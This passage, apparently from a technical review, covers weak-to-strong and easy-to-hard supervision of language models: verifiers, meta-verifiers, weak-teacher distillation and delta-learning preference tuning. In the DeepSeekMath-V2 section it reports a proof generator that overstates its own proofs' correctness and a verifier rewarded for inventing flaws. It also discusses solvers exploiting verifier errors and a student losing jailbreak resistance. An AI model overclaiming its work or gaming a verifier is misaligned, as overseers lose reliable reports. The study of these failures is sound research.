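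The coding experiment also supports reranking. Code Llama was finetuned on introductory questions from APPS, a set of programming problems, and an outcome reward model was trained on the same level. This reward model then served as the verifier, choosing among 16 programs for each test question. For the 34B model, the share of interview-level questions with a fully correct program rose from 6.0% with a single attempt to 10.7% with reranking. A model finetuned on all levels got 5.0% with one attempt. At competition level, the share rose from 1% to 3%, a gain of only two questions out of 100.

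The verifier can only choose from the programs the solver produces, and at least one of the 16 sampled programs was correct for 18.3% of the interview questions. The verifier selected a correct program for a little over half of those questions.

These scores are from 2024, and newer models score much higher. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro scored above 96.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American contest that is generally harder than MATH. MATH can therefore hardly separate leading models any more, and the 2024 figures are useful only for comparing training methods.

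### Training the solver itself on easy problems

A verifier has less to add if easy data already produces a good solver. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* argues that it does, even with very few examples. Most of its experiments either put eight or ten example questions in Llama-2 70B's prompt or finetune the model on 160. On college science questions, high school examples worked about as well as college ones.

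Eighth-grade science examples recovered only 74% of the improvement that college examples produced, but even third-grade examples recovered 57%.

The paper concludes that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. The examples might instead only show the model what format to answer in. The paper tests this with trivially simple questions in the same format, and finds that results depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as the format.

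Their tests mostly ask for knowledge in multiple-choice or yes-or-no form. On GSM8k, a set of multi-step school word problems, finetuning on easy problems transferred less well to hard ones. This fits the results on MATH. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* suggests that the solver learned only the format of an answer from the poorer PRM800K solutions, but learned how to solve problems from the better MetaMATH ones. That would explain why leaving out the hard problems made a difference mainly with MetaMATH. Easy examples are enough when training only draws out an existing ability, but when training teaches a new one, hard examples can help, and so can a verifier that stands in for them.

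### From answers to proofs

A verifier is most useful when there is no final answer to check, as with a proof. Even a correct numerical answer can come from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and find the faults in them. People labelled proofs from early versions of the system, and the trained verifier then helped label later proofs whose errors were harder to find. This resembles easy-to-hard supervision, although the researchers did not divide their problems into easy and hard.

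The verifier's training data came from an earlier DeepSeek model's attempts at 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to describe any problems it found and then give a score. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

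This reward gave a verifier full marks for scoring a bad proof correctly, even if the flaws it described didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts mark the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

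The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer, the generator. Left to assess its own work, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. So Shao and colleagues made it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessed score × quality of self-assessment

If the verifier scores a proof at 0.5, and the generator also scores it at 0.5 and describes its faults accurately, the generator's reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the generator instead scores the proof as perfect, its score is off by 0.5, so its reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. For a proof that the verifier scores at 0, the reward is 0.24 if the generator also scores it at 0 and describes its faults accurately, and 0 if the generator scores it as perfect. The generator gets the highest reward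 by finding and fixing the faults before it answers.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them, so Shao and colleagues used more computation for checking. The verifier wrote many separate analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reported a flaw, the meta-verifier assessed the report several times, and the majority of these assessments decided whether the flaw was real. If enough confirmed analyses gave the proof the lowest score it had received, that score became its label. If no reported flaw was confirmed, the label was 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

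The procedure uses the idea that checking is easier a second time, since confirming a reported flaw takes less skill than finding it. Suppose one analysis has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If 64 analyses are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, about 99.9%. The meta-verifier then only has to recognise the flaw from its description. But if the verifier always misses that kind of flaw, all 64 analyses will miss it too, and the proof will enter the training data as correct.

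For the hardest contest problems the system also used heavy computation at test time. It started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, kept rewriting the best ones in the light of the analyses, and stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, gold-medal level |
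| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and part of another, gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

These grades matter because the generator was trained to produce proofs that the verifier scored highly. If it had only learned to exploit the verifier's errors, experts should have rejected many of its proofs. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. The contest results don't show how much the automatic labels contributed, since the base model, the human labels and the search all helped.

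### Why hard problems expose a verifier's mistakes

A verifier is less useful on hard problems even if its error rates stay the same, because fewer of the solutions it checks are correct. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver succeeds half the time, about 95% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the solver succeeds once in 100 attempts, then out of 10,000 attempts the verifier accepts 90 correct solutions and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted solutions are correct. Reinforcement learning on those verdicts would reward more than five wrong solutions for every correct one.

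This can happen without the solver intending to deceive. Training makes whatever the verifier accepts more common, including solutions that only look right, so the verifier's error rate can rise as training goes on. In one example from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the model was asked for the surface area in square inches of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before reinforcement learning, it answered 6 (the correct answer is 864). Afterwards, it switched to short sentences beginning with "So" but still answered 6. This shows that training can change how a solution reads without correcting it, though one example can't show that the model was exploiting the verifier.

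Verifiers also make more mistakes on frontier problems. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong, counting a step as wrong if it lacked justification or depended on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as verifiers.

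Their main measure, balanced F1, combines the share of correct steps that a verifier passes (p) with the share of wrong steps that it catches (q):

balanced F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

A verifier that passes 95% of the correct steps and catches 10% of the wrong ones averages 52.5%, but its balanced F1 is only 18%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Balanced F1 is therefore low for verifiers that approve nearly everything, as the weaker models in the study did.

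A verifier's good score on easier problems can be badly misleading. When asked to find the first error in a solution, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised process reward model, scored 78.3% on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with many school-level problems, but 37.3% on the new one. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, fell from 58.0% to 2.5%. The drops are only partly due to harder problems, because the new solutions also came from stronger models and the marking was stricter. GPT-5 did best on the new benchmark, with 69.7% on the same task and 85.8% when it judged every step. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best verifiers of late 2026.

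Pandit and colleagues take their results as evidence that checking is easier than solving, because the three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. But this is a very easy test to pass. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had got right, so it would score the same at checking as at solving, and catching a single error would put it ahead. The ranking of the 29 models is evidence against the idea, since the best verifiers were roughly the models that are best at solving hard problems. A verifier may need a fair amount of solving ability before it can check at all.

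The study also tested whether more computation would help. Longer thinking raised the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61.5% to 74.6% when it judged every step. Taking a majority vote over several quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. That result doesn't necessarily count against DeepSeek's many parallel analyses, because DeepSeek doesn't rely on a majority vote. If only two of 16 analyses identify a real flaw, a majority vote discards the finding, while DeepSeek's procedure passes it to the meta-verifier. Parallel checking is probably worth the extra computation only with a second stage like this.

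Errors by stronger solvers are also harder to catch. All three models caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, more easily than errors by the others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own. A fixed verifier is therefore likely to miss more errors as the solver trained against it improves. DeepSeek addresses this by retraining the verifier in every round. Some methods avoid the problem by using no trained verifier, but their rewards have other weaknesses.

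### Training a verifier on noisy step labels

Labels for individual steps are expensive even where experts can supply them. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried to train a process reward model for biology without expert step labels. A typical question asks whether reducing the activity of one gene in a given cell type changes the activity of another. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning. A larger one, Qwen3-32B, judged every step under three prompts. Several small models also continued the reasoning from each step, and the researchers measured how often they reached the right answer. Each step's label was the majority vote of all these judgements.

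The name stands for "dual-consensus weak-to-strong", but "weak" here means noisy. The verifier trained on the labels was another Qwen3-4B, an eighth the size of the main judge, so the experiment does not show a strong student outperforming a smaller teacher.

Chan and colleagues assessed which labels to trust by checking whether the different judges agreed about a step and whether they also agreed about the 20 most similar steps. The second test draws on Lang and colleagues' theory that a student can correct errors surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours. Each step falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it passes both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The researchers selected chains of reasoning so that the four groups were about equally common, because random sampling would have produced mostly easy, uncontroversial steps or noise.

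The verifier was tested on choosing the best of eight answers about a type of cell that was not in its training data. Answers were scored by F1, which penalises both missed effects and false alarms. A single answer from the solver scored 53.2%, majority voting 55.6%, and the verifier trained on all 351,000 examples 64.0%. Training on 100,000 selected examples gave about 64.5%. Verifiers trained on PRM800K's mathematics scored only around 57.5%, so learning to check mathematical steps helped little in biology.

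Selecting the labels did not always improve the verifier. When a different model wrote the answers, the verifier trained on everything scored 70.6%, compared with 68.4% and 69.7% for two versions of the selection. On another task, which links genetic variants to disease, the selected data again did better, with 84.5% accuracy at best compared with 83.5% for the full data. So the selection can remove more than two thirds of the training examples with little loss of accuracy, but the evidence that it makes a better verifier is mixed.

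Both kinds of labelling depend on the true final answer to each question. The larger model was given this answer when it judged the steps, and the smaller models' continuations were checked against it. The method therefore makes step labels easier to produce, but only for problems that someone has already solved.

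## Can a weaker model teach a stronger one to reason?

In the 2023 experiments, the teacher gave each question a short label, such as "yes" or a chess move. A teacher that demonstrates reasoning writes out a whole solution, and the student learns to imitate every step, which leaves much more room for error. If a teacher gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 53% of its six-step solutions are free of mistakes. The student may also pick up a worse way of setting out problems than its own.

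The confidence loss doesn't help here, because it needs a short list of possible answers. Without a similar safeguard, imitation can do harm. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) finetuned Llama2-70b on MATH solutions written by Gemma-2b, which has about a thirty-fifth as many parameters. The student scored 10.0%, below its teacher's 11.6%.

Training on final answers alone doesn't solve the problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried this on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and the student scored 13.6%, below its teacher's 14.6%. When the answers came with written steps, the student scored 75.2%, slightly above its teacher's 74.8%. Shi and colleagues suggest that a strong student can use the steps to check the work and learn how to break a problem down, whereas it can learn only the mistake from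 a wrong answer on its own. A weak model's solutions therefore have some value, but a developer has to choose which ones to train on.

### Training on answers that two models share

Yang and colleagues split the training problems between teacher and student as in the 2023 experiments. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The teacher solves every question. The student solves them too, with four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt as examples.
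2. The researchers keep a question only if both models reach the same final answer, and they finetune the student on both solutions. On GSM8K they run a second round, in which two copies of the student, one finetuned on each model's solutions, replace the original pair.
3. The finetuned student writes ten new solutions to each question. If at least six reach the same answer, the researchers treat it as correct. Otherwise they drop the question.
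4. Each remaining question gives one pair for preference tuning, which always includes the teacher's solution. If the teacher reached the accepted answer, its solution is the chosen response, and the rejected one is a solution in which the student reached a different answer. If the teacher reached another answer, its solution is the rejected response, and the chosen one is a student solution with the accepted answer.

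In one example, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The teacher omits the doubling and answers 15. The student's solutions get the correct answer, 25, so preference tuning steers the student away from the teacher's mistake.

When the teacher and student agree on an answer, that is a good sign it is correct if there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the teacher answers 30% of questions correctly and the student 60%, independently, and when both are wrong they give the same answer a tenth of the time. Both models are right on 18% of questions and share a wrong answer on 2.8%, so about 87% of their shared answers are correct. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so the figure would be 39%. In the GSM8K experiments, 88 to 92% of the shared answers were correct, but on MATH, with Llama2-7b as the teacher, 46% were.

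The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last column uses ORPO, a variant of DPO.

| Test and teacher | Teacher | Student copying everything | Student after step 2 | Student after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 33.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 59.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.2 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | about 4.4 | about 5.8 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
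| MATH, Gemma-2b | 11.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | about 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 17.0 |

Llama2-70b trained on correct solutions scored about 72% on GSM8K and 17.8% on MATH. (These ceilings, and the scores marked "about", are calculated from the PGR figures that Yang and colleagues published.) The student taught by Mistral-7b reached the ceiling on GSM8K without seeing a correct answer. The MATH gains from preference tuning are much less certain because they amount to 5 to 11 problems out of 500. DPO lowered all three MATH scores.

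The teacher's mistakes do seem to help in preference tuning. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, DPO added 3.6 points on GSM8K, but when the student wrote both solutions in each pair, its score fell by 0.2 points.

Much of the rest of the gain was possible without training. Llama2-70b solved 18% of GSM8K problems when the prompt only told it to think step by step, but 56.5% when the prompt included four of Gemma-2b's solutions, which is as good as the student after step 2. With four better-chosen examples, it reached 64.1%, about the same as after the whole procedure. So Gemma-2b mostly drew out an ability the larger model already had.

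By 2024, the benefit on GSM8K and MATH had largely disappeared for newer models. Yang and colleagues found that prompting alone brought out most of Llama3-70b's ability on these tests, and that finetuning added little or made it worse. They therefore turned to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the teacher. The full procedure raised the student's score to 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for copying everything and 11.8% for the teacher. The test has 313 questions, so the student answered ten more correctly with the full procedure than by copying everything.

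### What filtering throws away

A filter for correct answers also tends to remove hard questions, because weak models get those wrong. Shi and colleagues measured this with a filter that needs only the teacher, which solves each question ten times. A question stays in the training set if enough of the solutions reach the same answer. As they raised the required share to 100%, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale, and counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% of the set to 4.3%. Raising the required share past a certain point made the student worse, even though its training labels became more accurate.

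Their remedy is to bring the discarded questions back once the student has improved. The finetuned student answers them ten times each, the same consistency filter removes doubtful answers, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on both sets. With Llama 3 8B Instruct teaching Llama 3 70B, the results were:

| Training of the 70B model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| All of the teacher's solutions | 75.2% | 27.2% |
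| Consistent solutions only | 80.3% | 34.4% |
| The same, plus recovered questions | 81.5% | 35.2% |
| Correct solutions | 80.4% | 33.2% |

The first filter produced most of the improvement. Adding the recovered questions without filtering them gave no benefit, and usually lowered the score slightly.

A PGR above 100% means the student beat its ceiling, but that ceiling is only its score after training on one set of correct solutions, and other solutions to the same problems may train it better. Small tests can also exaggerate PGR. One version of the method on a DeepSeek model had a PGR of 127% on 500 MATH problems but 107% on 5,000. The best threshold varied between tasks, so a developer would need some correct answers to find it. A consistency filter also doesn't catch the teacher's systematic errors.

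### Learning from a small model's long solutions

Later work used teachers that had already learned to reason at length. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) finetuned strong students on such a teacher's step-by-step solutions, or traces, with one trace per question. They call the method W2SR, for weak-to-strong reasoning. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest specialised in mathematics. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that another group had trained with reinforcement learning. All training questions came from levels 3 to 5 of MATH.

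Yuan and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained directly by reinforcement learning. Their best-known result is for the 7B student and the 1.5B teacher on MATH500:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.0% |
| Student before training | 60.2% |
| Student trained on all traces | 71.2% |
| Student trained on traces with correct answers | 79.0% |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning | 80.2% |

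Their measure works like PGR, with the reinforcement-learning score as the ceiling, and comes to (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%. It is also 94% with the student's own starting score in place of the teacher's. But the researchers got this figure by discarding the wrong traces, which requires a known answer to every training question. When they kept all the traces, the student recovered 58%.

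The other tests were OlympiadBench, the undergraduate-level MinervaMath, 40 problems from the American AMC contest, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. On average across the five tests, filtered traces from the 1.5B teacher recovered 71% of the gap for the 14B student and 69% for the 32B student. Larger teachers sometimes produced figures far above 100%, but these can be misleading. The 32B student of a 14B teacher recovered 175% of the gap by finishing about five points above its teacher, compared with about three points for reinforcement learning.

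Training a 7B student on filtered traces from a 1.5B teacher took one twenty-fifth as long as training it with reinforcement learning, and the average score was slightly higher. This saves time for a developer who can download a suitable teacher. A developer without one must first train it with reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues don't say whether their comparison includes that time. There is little reason to use a large teacher, though. On MATH, moving from a 1.5B to a 7B teacher improved a 32B student's score by 11.4%, but moving to a 32B teacher added only 0.4%.

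The method fails if the teacher is too weak and nobody filters its work. Traces from the 0.5B teacher, which solved 32.2% of the MATH problems, lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. Using only that teacher's correct traces raised the score to 69.2%. A developer who has no known answers to check the traces against therefore has to judge whether the teacher is good enough before relying on it.

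### Does the student learn mathematics or a habit?

The student might learn mathematical methods from the traces, or it might learn only the habit of working through a problem at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues present three pieces of evidence that this habit matters a great deal.

A 1.5B reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning was a better teacher than an ordinary 32B model, even though it solved fewer AMC problems (27.5% against 42.5%). A 7B student reached 71.2% on MATH when taught by the reasoning model and 67.2% when taught by the 32B model. Among the ordinary models, increasing the teacher's size from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference to how well it taught.

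The students' answers also became longer. On AMC problems, the 7B student's average answer grew from 883 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,546. Reinforcement learning increased the average to only 1,122.

The most striking evidence comes from training on nothing but traces with wrong answers. These are the average scores over the five tests:

| Student and teacher | Before training | Wrong traces only | All traces | Correct traces only |
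|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| 14B student, 7B teacher | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B student, 14B teacher | 38.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% |

Traces in which the teacher reached a wrong answer produced 65–83% of the improvement that correct traces did, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the teacher getting the answer right.

The students' improvement could still depend on the mathematical content of the traces, because a trace with a wrong answer may contain nine correct steps and one mistake. The students may also have learned less than their gains suggest, because their starting scores were low. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained student writes a short Python program and makes up its output. Training that stopped this would raise the score even if it taught no mathematics. A better test would compare training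 on wrong traces with training on equally long traces whose steps make no sense.

Yang and colleagues show that the way a solution is written can affect how well a student learns from it, even when correctness hardly differs. Their agreement filter kept teacher and student solutions to the same questions with the same final answers. With Gemma-2b as the teacher on GSM8K, about 73% of the teacher's solutions and 74% of the student's had no faulty steps. But a student finetuned on its own solutions scored 59.2%, while one finetuned on Gemma-2b's scored 42.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. If so, W2SR may have benefited from using teachers and students from the same Qwen2.5 family, and a teacher from another family might do less well.

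These results fit elicitation better than teaching. The teacher mostly changes how the student approaches a problem, and the student already has most of the ability to solve it. But correct traces worked best for all three students, so filtering for them is worthwhile wherever answers are available.

### Buying more samples from a smaller model

Even when a strong teacher is available, a weaker one may be better value. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared the two at equal computing cost. Generating text takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so if solutions are equally long,

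samples from small model / samples from large model = size of large model / size of small model

A developer can sample three solutions from Gemma2-9B with the compute needed for one from Gemma2-27B. Which option is more likely to produce a correct solution depends on the problem. If the small model solves it 20% of the time and the large one 40%, three attempts by the small model succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, compared with 0.40 for one attempt by the large model. If the rates are 30% and 70%, the large model does slightly better, with 0.70 against 0.66. On very hard problems, where both rates are tiny, the small model does better if its success rate is more than a third of the large model's.

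For each MATH training problem, Bansal and colleagues generated either three solutions with the 9B model and one with the 27B model, or thirty and ten. They kept the solutions with correct final answers. When the models generated three solutions and one, the 9B model's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) was 11% higher, and it produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. But its rate of false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, was 7% higher.

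The benefit of the extra solutions outweighed the harm from the extra errors. Gemma2-27B scored 5.8% higher (in relative terms) on MATH after training on the small model's solutions than after training on its own, and 4.3% higher with the larger budget. On GSM8K the advantage was only 1.2 to 1.5%. As judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the resulting models used faulty reasoning about equally often whichever data they were trained on. When the researchers took the same number of samples from both models, the small model's data was worse, so its advantage came from the larger number of samples.

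Known answers are again important. Without them, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models were wrong. Using another language model as a judge cut this to about 25%, but the larger model's data was then slightly better. However, 35 samples from Gemini 1.5 Flash could be bought for the price of one from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the Flash data gave better results even without known answers. The students in that comparison were smaller Gemma models, so the result supports buying cheap samples but is little evidence that weak models can teach strong ones.

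### Finding faults instead of supplying solutions

A weak model can also contribute without solving the problem. In *Woodpecker Distillation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one to interrupt a stronger model's reasoning with short suggestions, called patches, then trained the stronger model on the difference between patches that helped and those that didn't. The strong model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged 53.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, and the weak one, Gemma-3-4B-IT, averaged 36.8%. The two models are about the same size, so "weak" here means lower-scoring.

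The strong model first writes a solution. After 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the weak model proposes 16 patches, each at most 16 tokens long. The strong model continues from each patch, and a checker compares its final answer with the known one. The researchers keep only the points where some patches led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. This identifies where a small change can fix the solution, without the weak model having to search for the error.

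For the tokens that follow such a point, the method calculates how likely the strong model is to write each token after a helpful patch and after an unhelpful one. It then builds a target:

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability after helpful patches / probability after unhelpful patches)²

If a token has a probability of 0.30 after helpful patches and 0.15 after unhelpful ones, its weight in the target quadruples. A cap limits extreme ratios, and positions where the choice of patch makes little difference count for less. The strong model trains towards this target without seeing any patches, so it doesn't need the weak model afterwards.

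This raised the average from 53.4% to 54.8%, or about 25 more of the 1,763 problems. Finetuning the strong model on its own correct solutions, with the same questions and sampling budget, reached 53.8%. The largest gains, 10 and 13 percentage points, were on the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, but each contest has only 30 problems, so the model solved just three and four more. Wang and colleagues also report that imitating the patches directly works less well, but their results tables don't include that comparison.

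The improvement is small, but it seems to depend on having a second model. When the strong model wrote its own patches, the average stayed at 53.4%. It rose to 54.6% with Mistral-7B as the weak model, and to 54.7% in a repeat run with Gemma. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more from teachers whose mistakes differ from their own.

The weak model's suggestions also add little to training time. In each training step, writing them took 8 seconds, while completing and checking the solutions that followed took 1,182 seconds, about 86% of the total. The checker still needs a correct answer to every problem, and the method can only repair failures that a short hint would fix.

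## Can the difference between two weak models improve a stronger one?

A model that imitates a weaker one picks up its mistakes as well as its strengths. A comparison between two weak models can leave out many of those mistakes, because both models make them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that such a comparison can improve a model already better than both.

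The delta learning hypothesis concerns pairs of responses to the same prompt, where the "delta" is the difference in quality between the two. Even the better response is no better than what the student would write itself, so SFT on it should either not help or do harm. But preference tuning on the pair should make the student better than either response.

Geng and colleagues first tested this on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They removed responses from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

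### How DPO uses a pair

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. Each response gets a score, and the loss depends on the difference between the two scores:

score = (β / length) × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the frozen copy)

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a scaling constant, and length is the number of tokens. Dividing by length is a common refinement that Geng and colleagues used. When training starts, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the chosen response's score to 1 and the rejected one's to −1, the loss falls to 0.13.

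SFT trains the student to imitate the response itself. DPO only trains it to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the loss keeps falling as that gap grows, regardless of how good the chosen response is.

Geng and colleagues showed the consequence with a measure of quality that is easy to count: the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 when asked to include some. They then trained it on responses that mostly had fewer:

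| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with two sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with three sections | 6.1 |

In the run that raised the model's count to 81 bold sections, no training response had more than three. In one example, the model put nearly every word in bold. This is strong evidence that a model can extrapolate the difference between two responses, but no evidence that it learned what a good response looks like, since that much bold text doesn't improve a response.

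The effect was much smaller with a more realistic measure of quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of a 3B Llama model, so no chosen response could be better than what the 8B model already wrote. Its average score rose by 0.4 points. Reversing the preference lowered the average by 0.7 points, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it by 1.2.

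### Replacing the strong models in a training recipe

The largest test started from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for post-training Llama 3 models. For its preference data, a pool of models with up to 72 billion parameters answered about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the responses for roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one. Nobody rated the responses, because the larger model's response always counted as better. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

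They also tried two other pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | much stronger models | 63.0 |

The weak data therefore matched the original data. The 0.4-point lead means little, because the researchers tried several settings and random seeds and reported the best run, as the makers of Tülu 3 had done. Data from the same Qwen pair also matched the original preference data for another open model, OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

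Qwen 3B and the student had nearly the same average score, but Qwen 3B was much better on MATH (63.1 against 31.2), so the student's rise to 42.6 there isn't evidence that it learned from a weaker model. GSM8K provides clearer evidence, because Llama 3B scored slightly lower than the student there (75.7 against 76.0), and training on its pairs raised the student to 81.5. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges how well responses follow instructions, the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1, well past Qwen 3B's 17.8. That benchmark accounted for about a third of the gain in the student's average.

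Labelling the larger model's response as the better one worked about as well as asking a strong judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of them. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the student trained on the size-based labels. So the success of the weak data doesn't depend on having a strong judge.

To find out how good the chosen responses must be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student. DPO could help even with responses from the 1.5B model, though the gain was smaller because that model was much weaker than the student. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. A larger quality gap between chosen and rejected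 responses also helped, up to a gap of about 0.55 points when GPT-4o rated the responses on a five-point scale.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse, though their responses were among the best. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to produce either kind. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

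The student also became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Its score on three tests of resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the Qwen 3B pairs and to 79.1 with the original data. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the student was trained to prefer the responses of the model that was worse on this measure. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B and the student trained on that pair still fell to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts also contribute. A developer who uses model size to label which response is better should check which other traits change with size.

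### Why shared errors cancel

A toy case shows how two bad teachers can give good advice. Think of each model as an arrow, with v as the right direction and b as an error at right angles to it. One teacher is 0.3v + b and the other is 0.1v + b. If b is large, imitating either teacher mostly teaches the error. But the difference between them is

(0.3v + b) − (0.1v + b) = 0.2v

which points exactly the right way.

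Real teachers don't share all their errors. If the second teacher is 0.1v + c, the difference is 0.2v + b − c, and some error remains. Geng and colleagues proved that training can still succeed, at least for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let a be a model's alignment with the truth, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. With every arrow scaled to length 1, the condition for improvement is

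(a of better teacher − a of worse teacher) × (1 − a² of student) > a of student × overlap

The overlap measures how far the leftover error, b − c, points in the same direction as the student's own error. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. Their alignments are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, respectively, and the left side is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. Training helps if the overlap is below about 0.12. With an overlap of 0.3, the right side would be 0.24 and training would initially make the student worse.

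If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the overlap is usually tiny, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve this student. Even then, training must stop in time, because moving the student further along the difference eventually adds the leftover error as well.

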